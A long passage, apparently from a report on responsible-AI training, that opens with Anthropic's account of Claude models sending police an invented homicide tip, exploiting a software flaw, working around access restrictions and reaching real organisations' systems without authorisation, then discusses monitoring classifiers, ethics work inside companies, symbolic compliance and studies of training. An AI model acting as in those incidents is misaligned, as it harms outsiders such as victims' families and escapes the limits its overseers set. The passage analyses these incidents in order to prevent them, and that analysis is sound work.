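A real case shows why these omissions matter. On 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, describes this and other unintended actions Claude took on real websites. In other cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company did not publish how many incidents it found or how often they occurred.

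The false tip came from a test in which Claude had to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Claude reached a page about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter stopped the message before it reached detectives.

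Some common lessons would have helped much more than others:

| Lesson | Bearing on the false tip |
|---|---|
| Filtering harmful content | Little: the message was polite and would pass most filters |
| Comparing results across groups | None: the fault did not depend on a difference between groups |
| Writing a model card | Little: a card might warn that the model invents facts, but not that it could send them to the police |
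| Red teaming | Some: testers might have tried ordinary tasks on sensitive websites, although nobody attacked the model here |
| Least privilege | Strong: a model that could only read pages could not have sent the form |
| Monitoring | Strong: an alert could have stopped the message or revealed it the same day |
| Incident reporting | Strong: the police could have heard about it much sooner |

Anthropic had listed things Claude must not do, but the list had a gap. Least privilege means listing permitted actions instead, which is safer because anything left off the list stays forbidden. The researchers could have allowed forms only on approved sites, or used copies of real pages, with some loss of realism. Architects may encounter this principle in Anthropic's Professional exam, but knowing it helps only if someone recognises that an ordinary web form lets a model affect strangers. STPA might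 help the team recognise this, because they would have to list "submit a form" as a command and consider who acts on the result.

Monitoring has to look for the right behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This classifier would probably have missed the tip in the Philadelphia test, because Claude was supposed to visit live websites. Rijo reports that newer tooling blocked every case in the October report, which is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases and the next one may look different. After the event, the company made a decision not to deploy by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations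 until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably.

Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable" and said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Neither the families nor the detectives were Anthropic's customers in this test, so no customer complaint would have alerted the company. A course on incident reporting could teach builders to record what the system did, identify outsiders who might act on it, and tell them before the investigation is complete. That would shorten only the delay in reporting, because somebody has to notice the incident first.

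Four more serious incidents illustrate the supply-chain problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and later discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look. Testing the model alone would not have exposed the bad connection, because finding it required checking that the partner's environment matched its description.

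### What a short course can leave to others

No short course can cover all this. Google's course on privacy and safety takes about five hours, and adding a two-hour workshop on each of the four neglected subjects would bring it to 13 hours. Many employers want training that takes less than an hour. If the extra material replaced lessons on prompt injection or safety filters, builders might not learn skills they could use the next day, and might gain only a vague awareness of problems they can't solve.

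Other people are also responsible for some of what the programs leave out. A course can't give an engineer the authority to stop a launch, but her managers can. Rismani and colleagues note that when medical-device and car makers successfully adopted safety engineering, regulation and company organisation changed too. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that the law should assign responsibility according to what each supplier contributes, knows, controls and can prevent, while the organisation using the system remains primarily responsible. This would press the vendor to disclose a known danger, which training at the retailer could not do. Raji and colleagues would probably agree that engineers shouldn't bear all the responsibility, since they regard the engineer who solves everything alone as part of the problem.

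The defence is convincing for detailed instruction in law, community work or hazard analysis, but weaker for teaching engineers when to call in somebody else. An engineer who has never heard that a product can harm a courier driver won't ask for help from someone who knows how to talk to drivers. A program could explain in ten minutes where her job ends, and her employer could add a page of contacts. At the retailer, that page would include the person who can turn off automatic refunds on a Sunday night, the payment company's contact for suspected fraud, and whoever at the courier firm can correct a driver's record.

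## What happens to the lessons at work

A page of contacts helps an engineer only if the people on it can act. Suppose the retailer plans to launch its agent in a second country. Ten days before the launch, an engineer who has taken a good course tests the agent on dictated requests and finds that it still refuses a quarter of the valid ones from customers with imperfect English. She wants employees to handle all dictated requests until the developers fix the fault. To get this change, she has to tell somebody, find out who decides, get time for the work and perhaps delay the launch. Interviews with people who have sought changes like this show that a concern can fail at any of these steps, often without anybody disputing it.

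### Raising a concern and finding its owner

Her colleagues may well be friendlier than she expects. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, who generally found product teams agreeable. But some teams accepted a criticism and then said they wouldn't act on it. Others tried to pass all the work to the ethics staff, although the product team was the one that understood the model.

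Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them about their ethical concerns at work. Many blamed hostile or hierarchical managers for making it hard to speak up, but some found it harder to confront a boss they liked. One engineer said working remotely had helped, because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

Once an employee raises a problem, somebody has to take it on. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. One said that when someone raised algorithmic fairness at work, people tended to ask, "Whose job is this?" Fourteen of the 26 worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Some volunteers then had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews. In several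 cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed.

At the retailer, the data team looks after the model, the help desk handles complaints and the head of sales sets the launch date. Each could reasonably think that dictated requests are another department's problem, much as companies along a supply chain do.

Some companies have tried to solve this by appointing an owner. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at large technology companies, most of whom had some responsibility for ethics in their job titles. The researchers call them "ethics owners", after the corporate term for someone who oversees a project across the organisation but isn't solely responsible for it. These owners were often unsure which department they belonged in, since legal, policy, research and product design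 all had some claim to ethics. They also debated whether to report to an executive who runs the technology or to one who deals with the outside world.

Even when a company appoints an owner, builders may not find that person. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The check was small and informal, but it suggests that an ethics team can be almost unknown to the people it is meant to advise, even when researchers know it well.

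Frequent reorganisations make matters worse. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier projects had tried. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) recounts how Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and said it had moved individual staff into product teams. An ethics worker inside a product team hears about problems sooner, but she may also report to the manager whose launch she needs to delay.

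### Time, targets and launch dates

Product managers usually control the time and money for a fix. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that nobody was antagonistic, but teams would say, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

Managers have good reasons to protect a release date. The retailer may have bought advertising and hired help-desk staff for the new country. Changes also cost less at the design stage. Ethics workers reported good experiences when teams consulted them at that stage, but teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before release. An early review would only partly help the retailer's engineer, because nobody could have measured the agent's trouble with dictation before the agent was built.

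Her proposal would also hurt a number that her manager cares about. Suppose the agent settles 90% of requests without an employee, and a fifth of all requests are dictated. If employees take over the dictated ones, the agent's share falls to

0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

or 72%. Everyone on the team will see that drop. If the new country resembles the old one, about 400 more customers a month will get refunds they are owed, but no target counts them. Ali and colleagues found the same imbalance at technology companies, where promotions depended on measures such as revenue and monthly users. One ethics worker had received the advice that everything would change if the chief executive made an ethics measure one of the company's main targets.

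Such a measure is hard to design. Engineers given a fairness toolkit asked one ethics worker whether the threshold to reach was 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. Meanwhile, the person who wants to slow things down usually has to prove the case for doing so. The intern with three bosses worked at a company that made its money from users' engagement. His team had to show convincingly that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by restraining it, and he never saw evidence that strong. A company can easily estimate how much money a delay will cost it this quarter, but the harm from going ahead is uncertain and may fall on somebody else.

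Many people therefore put their concerns in terms their managers already accept. One ethics worker rarely said "fairness" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. A machine-learning researcher in the study by Widder and colleagues worried about a project on facial identification, which finds out who is in a picture. He argued that the team was too small for such a hard task and persuaded his managers to switch to the easier task of verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. Some people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

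These are useful skills, and a course could teach them in an afternoon. The retailer's engineer might point out that wrongly refused customers call the help desk and leave bad reviews. But the method works only while the ethical choice is also good for business. The threat of bad publicity works best for problems that would make a good story, and a journalist may not be interested in four hundred people who each lose $60.

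### How far an objection can go

Widder and colleagues found that the outcome depended heavily on how much of the company's business a concern called into question.

| What the engineer questioned | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry error |
| A feature | An app that would track employees' locations at all times | The manager sympathised but rejected a fix as too much work |
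| A whole product | A model to find people likely to take on unsustainable debt | The engineer resigned and doubted that the firm could finish without them |
| The business itself | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

The crane company had a strong incentive to listen because several well-publicised accidents had already made everyone nervous. The retailer's engineer is asking for something between a bug fix and a feature change, and she is probably more likely to get it if she calls it a bug fix.

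Even a small, sensible request can fail. One engineer had to write software that rounded the map coordinates of properties when deciding whether they qualified for insurance. He realised that rounding would wrongly deny cover to some people near a boundary. He had lost belongings in a flood himself, so he knew what that could mean. He proposed adding a third answer, besides yes and no, that would tell staff to check further. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. A better course probably wouldn't have helped him, since he had already noticed the harm, understood its cause and designed a modest remedy.

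Others had more success by refusing. An engineer on hospital software refused to put patients at risk by rushing out an update, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management reconsidered whether it needed the update. Other engineers resisted quietly, including one who deliberately did a poor job on a tool for getting past spam filters. Quiet resistance may delay a harmful product, but it leaves managers unaware that anybody objects.

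Quitting or refusing work had mixed results. One contractor heard that the client cancelled the project after he left. Another engineer turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wondered whether it would have been better to accept and do the work badly.

Whether people can take such risks depends on circumstances unrelated to their knowledge of AI. Engineers said it was easier to act if they had savings, no dependants, or parents who would take them in. One could do without the salary because of life insurance money from a father's death. Another explained that Indian engineers on American H-1B work visas who lose their jobs must find new ones quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever is available.

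Specialists face similar risks. One ethics worker in the study by Ali and colleagues had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected to discover a serious problem near a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Ali and colleagues argue that the burden falls hardest on people from marginalised groups, who often care most about the work because they have experienced discrimination. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google became international news.

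These studies can't show how often objections fail. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had an ethical concern. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so some of the worst cases may be missing. Engineers whose managers fixed a problem the same day may also have forgotten it. But although the three studies recruited people in different ways, they all describe companies that leave changing a product largely to whoever noticed the problem.

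Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics training should help engineers build the power to solve problems, especially together, as well as spot them. They cite a survey of university technology ethics courses in which fewer than a quarter touched on the systems of power, such as financial models and pricing, that engineers would have to work within. Their participants rarely thought of collective action, and only two mentioned unions. Many employers would hesitate to pay for a course on organising against management, but they could at least teach staff whom to approach when a manager says no.

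### Since generative AI

Most of these interviews took place between 2019 and 2022, before generative AI became part of ordinary products. Formal procedures have since become more common. Few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described mandatory impact assessments that sent sensitive products to a committee, but Microsoft now has a large system for reviewing generative AI products before release. Engineers at a company with such a system have somewhere to take a concern, which many of Rakova's interviewees lacked.

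It is less clear whether the concern is now more likely to change the product. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with seven practitioners and a survey of 51, with the findings checked by four experts. It concludes that companies still fail to build ethical decisions into everyday software work, and that practitioners lack practical frameworks for doing so. The sample is small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a larger survey from 2024, in which over half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. That figure doesn't show whether they objected at the time or what happened if they did.

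An engineer can often put a price on an AI agent's mistake more easily than on a biased ranking, because a wrong payment has an amount and a date. This may help her argument when the mistake costs the company money, but much less when it costs only customers.

### When a procedure becomes a symbol

Suppose the retailer responds by creating a fairness review. Every team completes a form, an ethics owner signs it, and every engineer takes an annual course, but the agent still refuses dictated requests. Sociologists call this decoupling, a separation between an organisation's formal structures and what it does or achieves. Teams may ignore the policy, or they may follow it even though it does little for customers. The second problem is harder to detect because everyone can truthfully say they did the review. Research cited by Ali and colleagues suggests that this problem is more likely where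 outcomes are hard to measure, as they often are with fairness.

The sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman studied how such structures come to satisfy the law, using the example of employment discrimination in the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in very general terms. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, describes what followed. Employers created grievance procedures, diversity training and formal evaluations. When workers sued, the employers' lawyers pointed to these measures. Judges at first mentioned them occasionally, then began to treat them as relevant. In 1998 the Supreme Court accepted grievance procedures as a defence in certain harassment cases. After that, a judge could check that a procedure existed and pay little attention to whether it had stopped any harassment.

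Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law is supposed to control help decide what the law requires. Symbolic compliance results when these organisations adopt visible structures that signal obedience, whether or not those structures serve the law's purpose.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures, and eventually inferred that an employer had not discriminated merely because it had them. Judges deferred most when the workers had little power and when the legal argument depended on features of the organisation that a court couldn't observe. The sample included only disputes that reached a written opinion, so it is weaker evidence about cases that employers settled.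 Dobbin, who strongly supports the theory, adds that employers tend to settle the cases they might lose, which leaves precedents that favour them.

Something similar may have happened in privacy law. In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) draws on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance software. He argues that people confuse "toothless trainings, audits, and paper trails" with actually obeying the law. Compliance staff can interpret a vague rule as a duty to reduce the company's legal risk. Clear rules often require a process, and software can produce the records without anyone protecting a customer's data.

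Audits don't necessarily solve the problem. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described audits as "rituals of verification". Auditors often examine an organisation's own system of controls because the underlying work is too large or specialised to inspect directly. Organisations then arrange their work so that it leaves evidence an auditor can check. An auditor might confirm that the retailer holds a fairness review every month and keeps the minutes, without testing a dictated refund. This check is still useful, since a company that can't produce any minutes probably isn't doing the reviews. The danger is that managers or customers will treat the certificate as evidence about the refunds.

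AI training could easily become a symbol of this kind. If the retailer's agent later harms somebody, the retailer's lawyers will produce the attendance records that Germany's regulator recommends keeping. European regulators will be tempted to accept those records as proof of care, much as American judges were with grievance procedures, though they may not do so.

### Symbols without bad intentions

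Critics often call such arrangements ethics washing. Ali and colleagues quote one definition: "fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest in equitable AI systems". In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti connects the practice with companies that use the language of ethics to fend off regulation. The charge implies a purpose, so a company that creates an ethics board mainly to impress legislators is ethics washing even if the board does some good.

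Symbolic compliance can occur without such a purpose, even when the retailer's ethics owner cares deeply about customers, the course is well made and the managers believe their review works. Waldman told TeachPrivacy that he blamed the fault in corporate privacy programs on corporate structures that co-opt privacy professionals, not on those professionals being bad people or not caring.

Metcalf and colleagues make a similar argument about ethics owners, whose work competes with the industry's older commitments to meritocracy (trusting the most talented people to make the decisions), technological solutionism (expecting technology to fix social problems) and market fundamentalism (treating commercial success as the test of what is worth doing). An ethics owner who shares these assumptions may sincerely look for a better dictation model and never ask whether an agent should decide refunds.

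Journalists can expose a company that lies about its ethics work, but exposure won't do much to change a sincere company whose managers earn bonuses for automation. Bietti warns against "ethics bashing", in which critics dismiss ethics altogether because companies have misused the word. Ali and colleagues also think the accusation of ethics washing is too simple, because the workers they interviewed sometimes got products changed.

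### The case for compliance

The legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a much more hopeful conclusion about corporate privacy work. They described how nine leading privacy professionals at multinational corporations filled gaps in the law. As Rakova and colleagues summarise the research, vague outside rules gave these professionals autonomy and power because companies had to rely on their judgement. With no precise list of requirements to complete, a company needed somebody who could work out what customers and regulators would expect next. Bamberger and Mulligan recommended getting privacy onto the board's agenda, appointing a leader who works across departments, and building expertise within each business unit.

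Waldman expects compliance staff to use vague rules to protect the company, whereas Bamberger and Mulligan found privacy officers using them to protect customers. Both can happen, and which one does probably depends largely on outside pressure. The American privacy officers worked while the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, was becoming more active, and while advocates and journalists were watching. An officer in that position can tell the board that doing too little may be expensive. If nobody outside is likely to object, the company will usually choose the cheapest interpretation of a vague rule.

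The evidence on each side has an obvious weakness. Privacy officers chosen as leaders in their field probably had more influence than most, and they had reason to describe their jobs as important. Waldman's evidence is broader because he also talked to engineers and people selling compliance software, but he was looking for symbols of compliance in an industry that produces many, so he was likely to find them.

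Like the privacy rules, the EU's AI literacy duty is open-ended, but it is not very demanding, particularly since the July 2026 amendments. By Bamberger and Mulligan's reasoning, the duty would help the retailer's engineer more if regulators investigated a few firms whose training had plainly failed.

Critics of compliance also have to consider that, before companies had formal procedures, they often had volunteers who did valuable work in their own time and sometimes risked their careers. One person told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. A company that takes this view will do more once it can be fined. The ethics workers interviewed by Ali and colleagues agreed that regulation would make executives take the subject seriously, though some feared uniform rules, such as one requiring every platform to collect demographic information about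 its users.

Procedures can also protect workers who object, as builders hoped the fairness checklist would. One ethics worker said that arguing loudly for a delay was risky because it "was not built into the process". If the retailer required a test on dictated requests before every launch, the engineer would only have to report a failed test. One engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues worked at a company where nobody had to take part in military projects, so refusing one took no courage. Ali's interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists, but acknowledged that a form could bring a product to the attention of expert reviewers, who would ask better questions.

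But a formal channel can fail to protect the people who use it. Dobbin reports that nearly half of American workers who complain of discrimination say they faced retaliation, decades after employers began setting up grievance procedures. So the retailer should protect the engineer from retaliation as well as give her a form. It could let her take a concern to someone outside her manager's chain of command, and have that person check a year later how her career has gone.

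Some scholars who take Edelman's theory seriously think symbolic measures can come to have real effects. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managers' reinterpretation of the law is not always harmful, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) examines when symbolic structures might be effective. A training program that began as a gesture can produce people who expect the company to follow through, and an ethics owner hired to reassure the press may be persuasive and stubborn enough to change what the company does.

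### Telling symbolic from substantive compliance

The number of people trained or products reviewed doesn't show whether a company's compliance is substantive, because a purely symbolic program could produce the same figures. An outsider would learn more from what happened after the reviews. In a survey cited by Ali and colleagues, 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. A company could publish how many recommendations its reviewers made, how many its teams carried out within three months, and how many launches it delayed as a result.

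Such figures are ambiguous. If 200 reviews led to no changes, the reviewers may be powerless, or the teams may have fixed everything beforehand because they knew the reviewers were strict. To find out which, the company could disguise 20 old products with known faults and send them through review. If the reviewers caught 16 of the faults, they would clearly be examining the products, but if they caught three, they would probably be checking little more than whether the forms are complete.

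| Evidence | Suggests a symbol | Suggests substance |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the review | After the launch date is fixed | During design, and again after testing |
| Reviewer's authority | Can only advise | Can delay a launch, and has done so |
| Managers' targets | Only growth, speed and cost | Also harm to customers, such as wrongful refusals |
| People who object | Leave, or stop raising concerns | Still work there and get promoted |
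| Checks by outsiders | Read policies and attendance lists | Also test the product |

Authority is probably the most informative of these and the easiest to fake, since a company can grant a veto that nobody dares to use. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop with 13 groups of people interested in responsible AI, and several groups wanted the power to stop an AI system regardless of other considerations. An absolute veto may go too far for a refund agent, because a cautious reviewer could block a useful product over a trivial fault. The retailer could instead let a reviewer delay any launch by two weeks, and require the chief executive to give written reasons for launching sooner.

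An auditor with only a day at the retailer could skip most of the policies and pick ten concerns that employees raised in the past year. For each one, the auditor would find out who received it, how long they took to answer and whether the product changed, then talk to the person who raised it. In the engineer's case, the auditor could also dictate a few refund requests to the agent and see whether an employee answers.

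## Whether training changes what builders do

Employers who rely on training assume that it changes what people do, but few researchers have been able to test this. An auditor can find out whether somebody fixed the retailer's agent by dictating refund requests to it, but not whether the engineer's course contributed to the fix. The engineer may have been just as careful before taking the course.

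### Four outcomes

People can enjoy a course, learn from it, work differently afterwards, and cause less harm as a result. These are separate outcomes that need different evidence.

| Outcome | Evidence the retailer could collect |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Engineers rate the course highly on a feedback form |
| Knowledge | They can explain why an average may hide a problem with dictated requests |
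| Behaviour at work | They test dictated requests before the next launch |
| Harm in deployment | The agent wrongly refuses fewer customers |

An engineer might love a course and forget it within a month, or remember all of it and still be overruled on the launch date. Feedback forms and quizzes are easy to administer, but measuring behaviour requires observing people at work after the course. Any later change in harm is hard to attribute to training, because managers, vendors and customers also influence it.

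### Workshops at Meta and Google

Stoyanovich and colleagues at New York University designed their workshops with Meta's responsible-AI team. About 20 people came to the first of four one-hour pilot sessions in 2022, but many had dropped out by the fourth. For 2023 the researchers cut the course to two sessions of two hours each and spent half the time on small-group work on real cases, including the targeting of housing advertisements. Some groups got a handout praising the system, and others got a critical one. Each group listed the people affected, the benefits and harms to them, and possible remedies. At the end, participants wrote their own cases on subjects such as insurance claims.

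The 38 workshop participants included 12 engineers or research scientists, 10 designers and 9 project managers. All of them completed a survey beforehand, but only 16 completed the one afterwards. Those 16 rated their knowledge at 4.84 on average before the workshop and 6.94 after it, and all of them said they felt motivated to apply the lessons at work.

The participants' ratings are good evidence of satisfaction but weaker evidence of knowledge, because people can overrate what they have learned. If the other 22 participants learned nothing, the average gain across the whole group would be about 0.9 points instead of 2.1. They probably learned something, but just over half of those at the first session returned for the second. The researchers noticed that by the last exercise people used more responsible-AI concepts and identified conflicts between stakeholders faster. This observation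 doesn't depend on self-ratings, but the less interested participants may have left by then. Participants said they had too little time to explore remedies, which is probably the part of the exercise closest to their jobs. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers did not check what participants did in the following months.

Google's workshops train whole teams. In *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023), Lange, Keeling and colleagues argue that teaching individuals is not enough, because someone who learns to recognise an ethical problem may lack the vocabulary or confidence to persuade colleagues. They use "moral imagination" to mean the ability to notice that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views. A workshop lasts one or two days. Facilitators write a story about the future of the team's technology, and participants play users,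 regulators or people who want to misuse the technology. The team then discusses which values are at stake and writes commitments for its planning documents.

*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) looks back on more than 70 of these workshops, with about 1,000 participants. Teams that wrote specific commitments into their planning documents tended to keep discussing those commitments. Workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little lasting effect. The retailer would probably forget a promise to be fairer to customers with accents, but "test 300 dictated requests by 1 March" gives somebody a task.

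One team shelved even its specific commitments after a corporate restructuring, although its presentation and internal website kept the discussion going. Teams near a major launch tended to postpone taking part, even though that was when it mattered most. Some participants saw ethics as an obstacle, often because of a recent mandatory ethics course or disappointing review, so a bad course may make the next one harder to teach.

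These observations concern behaviour at work, but they come from facilitators' notes, interviews and unsystematic follow-up. The teams were volunteers, and those that wrote specific commitments may have been more serious from the start. Lange and colleagues were all current or former Google employees, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out self-serving bias. In 2023 they wrote that they were studying the method's effectiveness empirically in separate work, but the 2026 paper still has no formal evaluation of outcomes.

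### An experiment with a code of ethics

Random assignment avoids the bias that can arise when people volunteer for training. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) used it to test the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The study asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

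The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for students or professionals. In one dilemma, a developer could either stay late at the office or copy the employer's data to a personal drive and work at home. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose to copy the data (10%), compared with six of the other 56 (11%). Most people chose to stay late even without seeing the code, so there was little room for improvement.

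The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If opinion on a dilemma were evenly split, groups of 49 and 56 would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 27-point difference in percentages, and a much lower chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, which may have made them more careful. Participants stated their intentions, which lie somewhere between knowledge and behaviour. Although a code of ethics is a very weak form of training, the result is a reason to doubt that giving one to developers changes much.

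A real scandal may be more memorable. One dilemma given to students resembled the Volkswagen case, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who recognised the story would have written such software, and the other students were significantly more willing to. People who follow the news may be more cautious anyway, so this doesn't show that hearing the story changed anyone's mind, but instructors could easily test whether it does.

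Boyd's datasheet experiment came closer to real work, because participants planned a project, but it too ended before anyone built anything.

### Phishing training at a hospital

Computer security offers better data on behaviour because an employer can count clicks. Phishing emails trick people into opening harmful links or giving away passwords. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The employer sent each of them a fake phishing email every month for eight months. Employees who clicked on the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

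On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The wording of the email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, and 31% on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than those who started one but didn't finish. Ho and colleagues think this difference may partly reflect real learning, since employees who finished a static page showed no benefit. But answering a series of questions takes more effort than scrolling to the bottom of a page, so the employees who finished the interactive exercise may simply have been the most conscientious.

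The hospital also required an annual security course. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were more than a year out of date. This is only a correlation, but it fits other research that Ho and colleagues cite, in which training raised scores on security quizzes but the gains disappeared after four or five months.

The trial gives strong reason to doubt brief training that people did not ask for, such as a five-minute video on responsible AI, but much weaker reason to doubt a 30-hour course with live discussion. Clicking on a link is also a quick mistake by one person, whereas a launch decision may take a team several weeks. Builders therefore have more time to remember what they learned, but more colleagues can overrule them.

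### Ethics teaching and misconduct

Research on ethics teaching shows a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour. In 2009, Waples and colleagues published a meta-analysis that combined earlier studies of business ethics teaching. According to a summary by SIOP, a professional society for workplace psychologists, they found that teaching had a medium to large effect on moral reasoning, a small effect on awareness of ethical issues and no beneficial effect on behaviour. Only two studies had measured behaviour, so this is weak evidence that teaching fails to change it. Lessons about a particular job worked better than lessons in general ethical skills, which supports the educators who prefer cases from learners' own work.

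Later reviews are somewhat more positive. *How Do We Know What Works?*, by Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues, reports that recent meta-analyses found a positive effect overall, though it varied considerably between programs. *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online* calls the effects in most studies "modest at best", but notes signs of improvement. Training can also backfire. The intervention in *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* seemed to encourage people to rationalise, and the results did not support the study's main hypothesis. The paper suggests that reforming research institutions may work better than reforming individuals.

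The most encouraging evidence comes from finance. In 2010, the qualifying exam for American investment advisers changed to give less space to rules and ethics and more to technical material. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the version with more rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely to leave employers experiencing scandals, and such departures predicted future scandals.

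The two versions of the exam were not randomly assigned, so differences between advisers who qualified before 2010 and those who qualified later may partly reflect when they entered the profession. Kowaleski and colleagues argue that differences in who took the exam do not fully explain the result, and that the exam seems to have affected what advisers considered acceptable. If AI exams work the same way, their balance of topics matters, and AWS's decision to give responsible AI only a small share of its AI Practitioner exam could affect what builders consider acceptable long after they take it.

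The finding about advisers may not fully apply to AI builders. An adviser can often decide alone whether to mislead a client, under well-established rules, while an engineer shares most decisions with a team and the right answer may be unclear. Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019) quotes Kowaleski as saying that such research is rare because it is difficult to observe both the training and what people do later. This would be even harder for AI builders, because a faulty product is seldom one person's work.

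### Why trained teams may look better

The studies differ in how far they followed people after training, and in whom they compared them with.

| Evidence | Furthest outcome measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoyanovich and colleagues: Meta workshops | Knowledge, mostly self-rated | The same people before and after | Higher ratings |
| Lange and colleagues: Google workshops | Behaviour at work, observed informally | No untrained group | Commitments in planning documents lasted longer |
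| McNamara and colleagues: ACM code | Intended behaviour | Random assignment | No significant difference |
| Waples and colleagues: business ethics | Behaviour, in two studies | Many studies combined | No benefit to behaviour |
| Ho and colleagues: phishing | Behaviour at work | Random assignment | 1.7 points fewer failures |
| Kowaleski and colleagues: adviser exam | Behaviour at work | Advisers with the same employer, place and year | A quarter less likely to commit misconduct |

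None of these studies links AI training or certification to incidents, audit results or changes in a released product. Research on surgical checklists, by contrast, has measured deaths, with mixed results.

A company could easily find such a link in its own records, but the link would be hard to interpret. Suppose the retailer offers a voluntary course to 200 engineers. Half of them are careful and find 60% of serious faults, and the other half find 20%. If 80 careful engineers and 20 others sign up, the volunteers will find 52% of serious faults and everybody else 28%, a gap of 24 percentage points that would appear even if the course taught nothing.

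Comparing companies has the same problem. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. But organisations that pay for more training probably also buy better software and hire more security staff. A fall in incidents at Microsoft, for example, could come from its training or from its product reviews.

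Incident counts can also mislead in the opposite direction, because engineers who have learned to recognise and report incidents will report more of them. A company that judged a good course by the number of reports might conclude that the course had made the product more dangerous.

### A feasible trial

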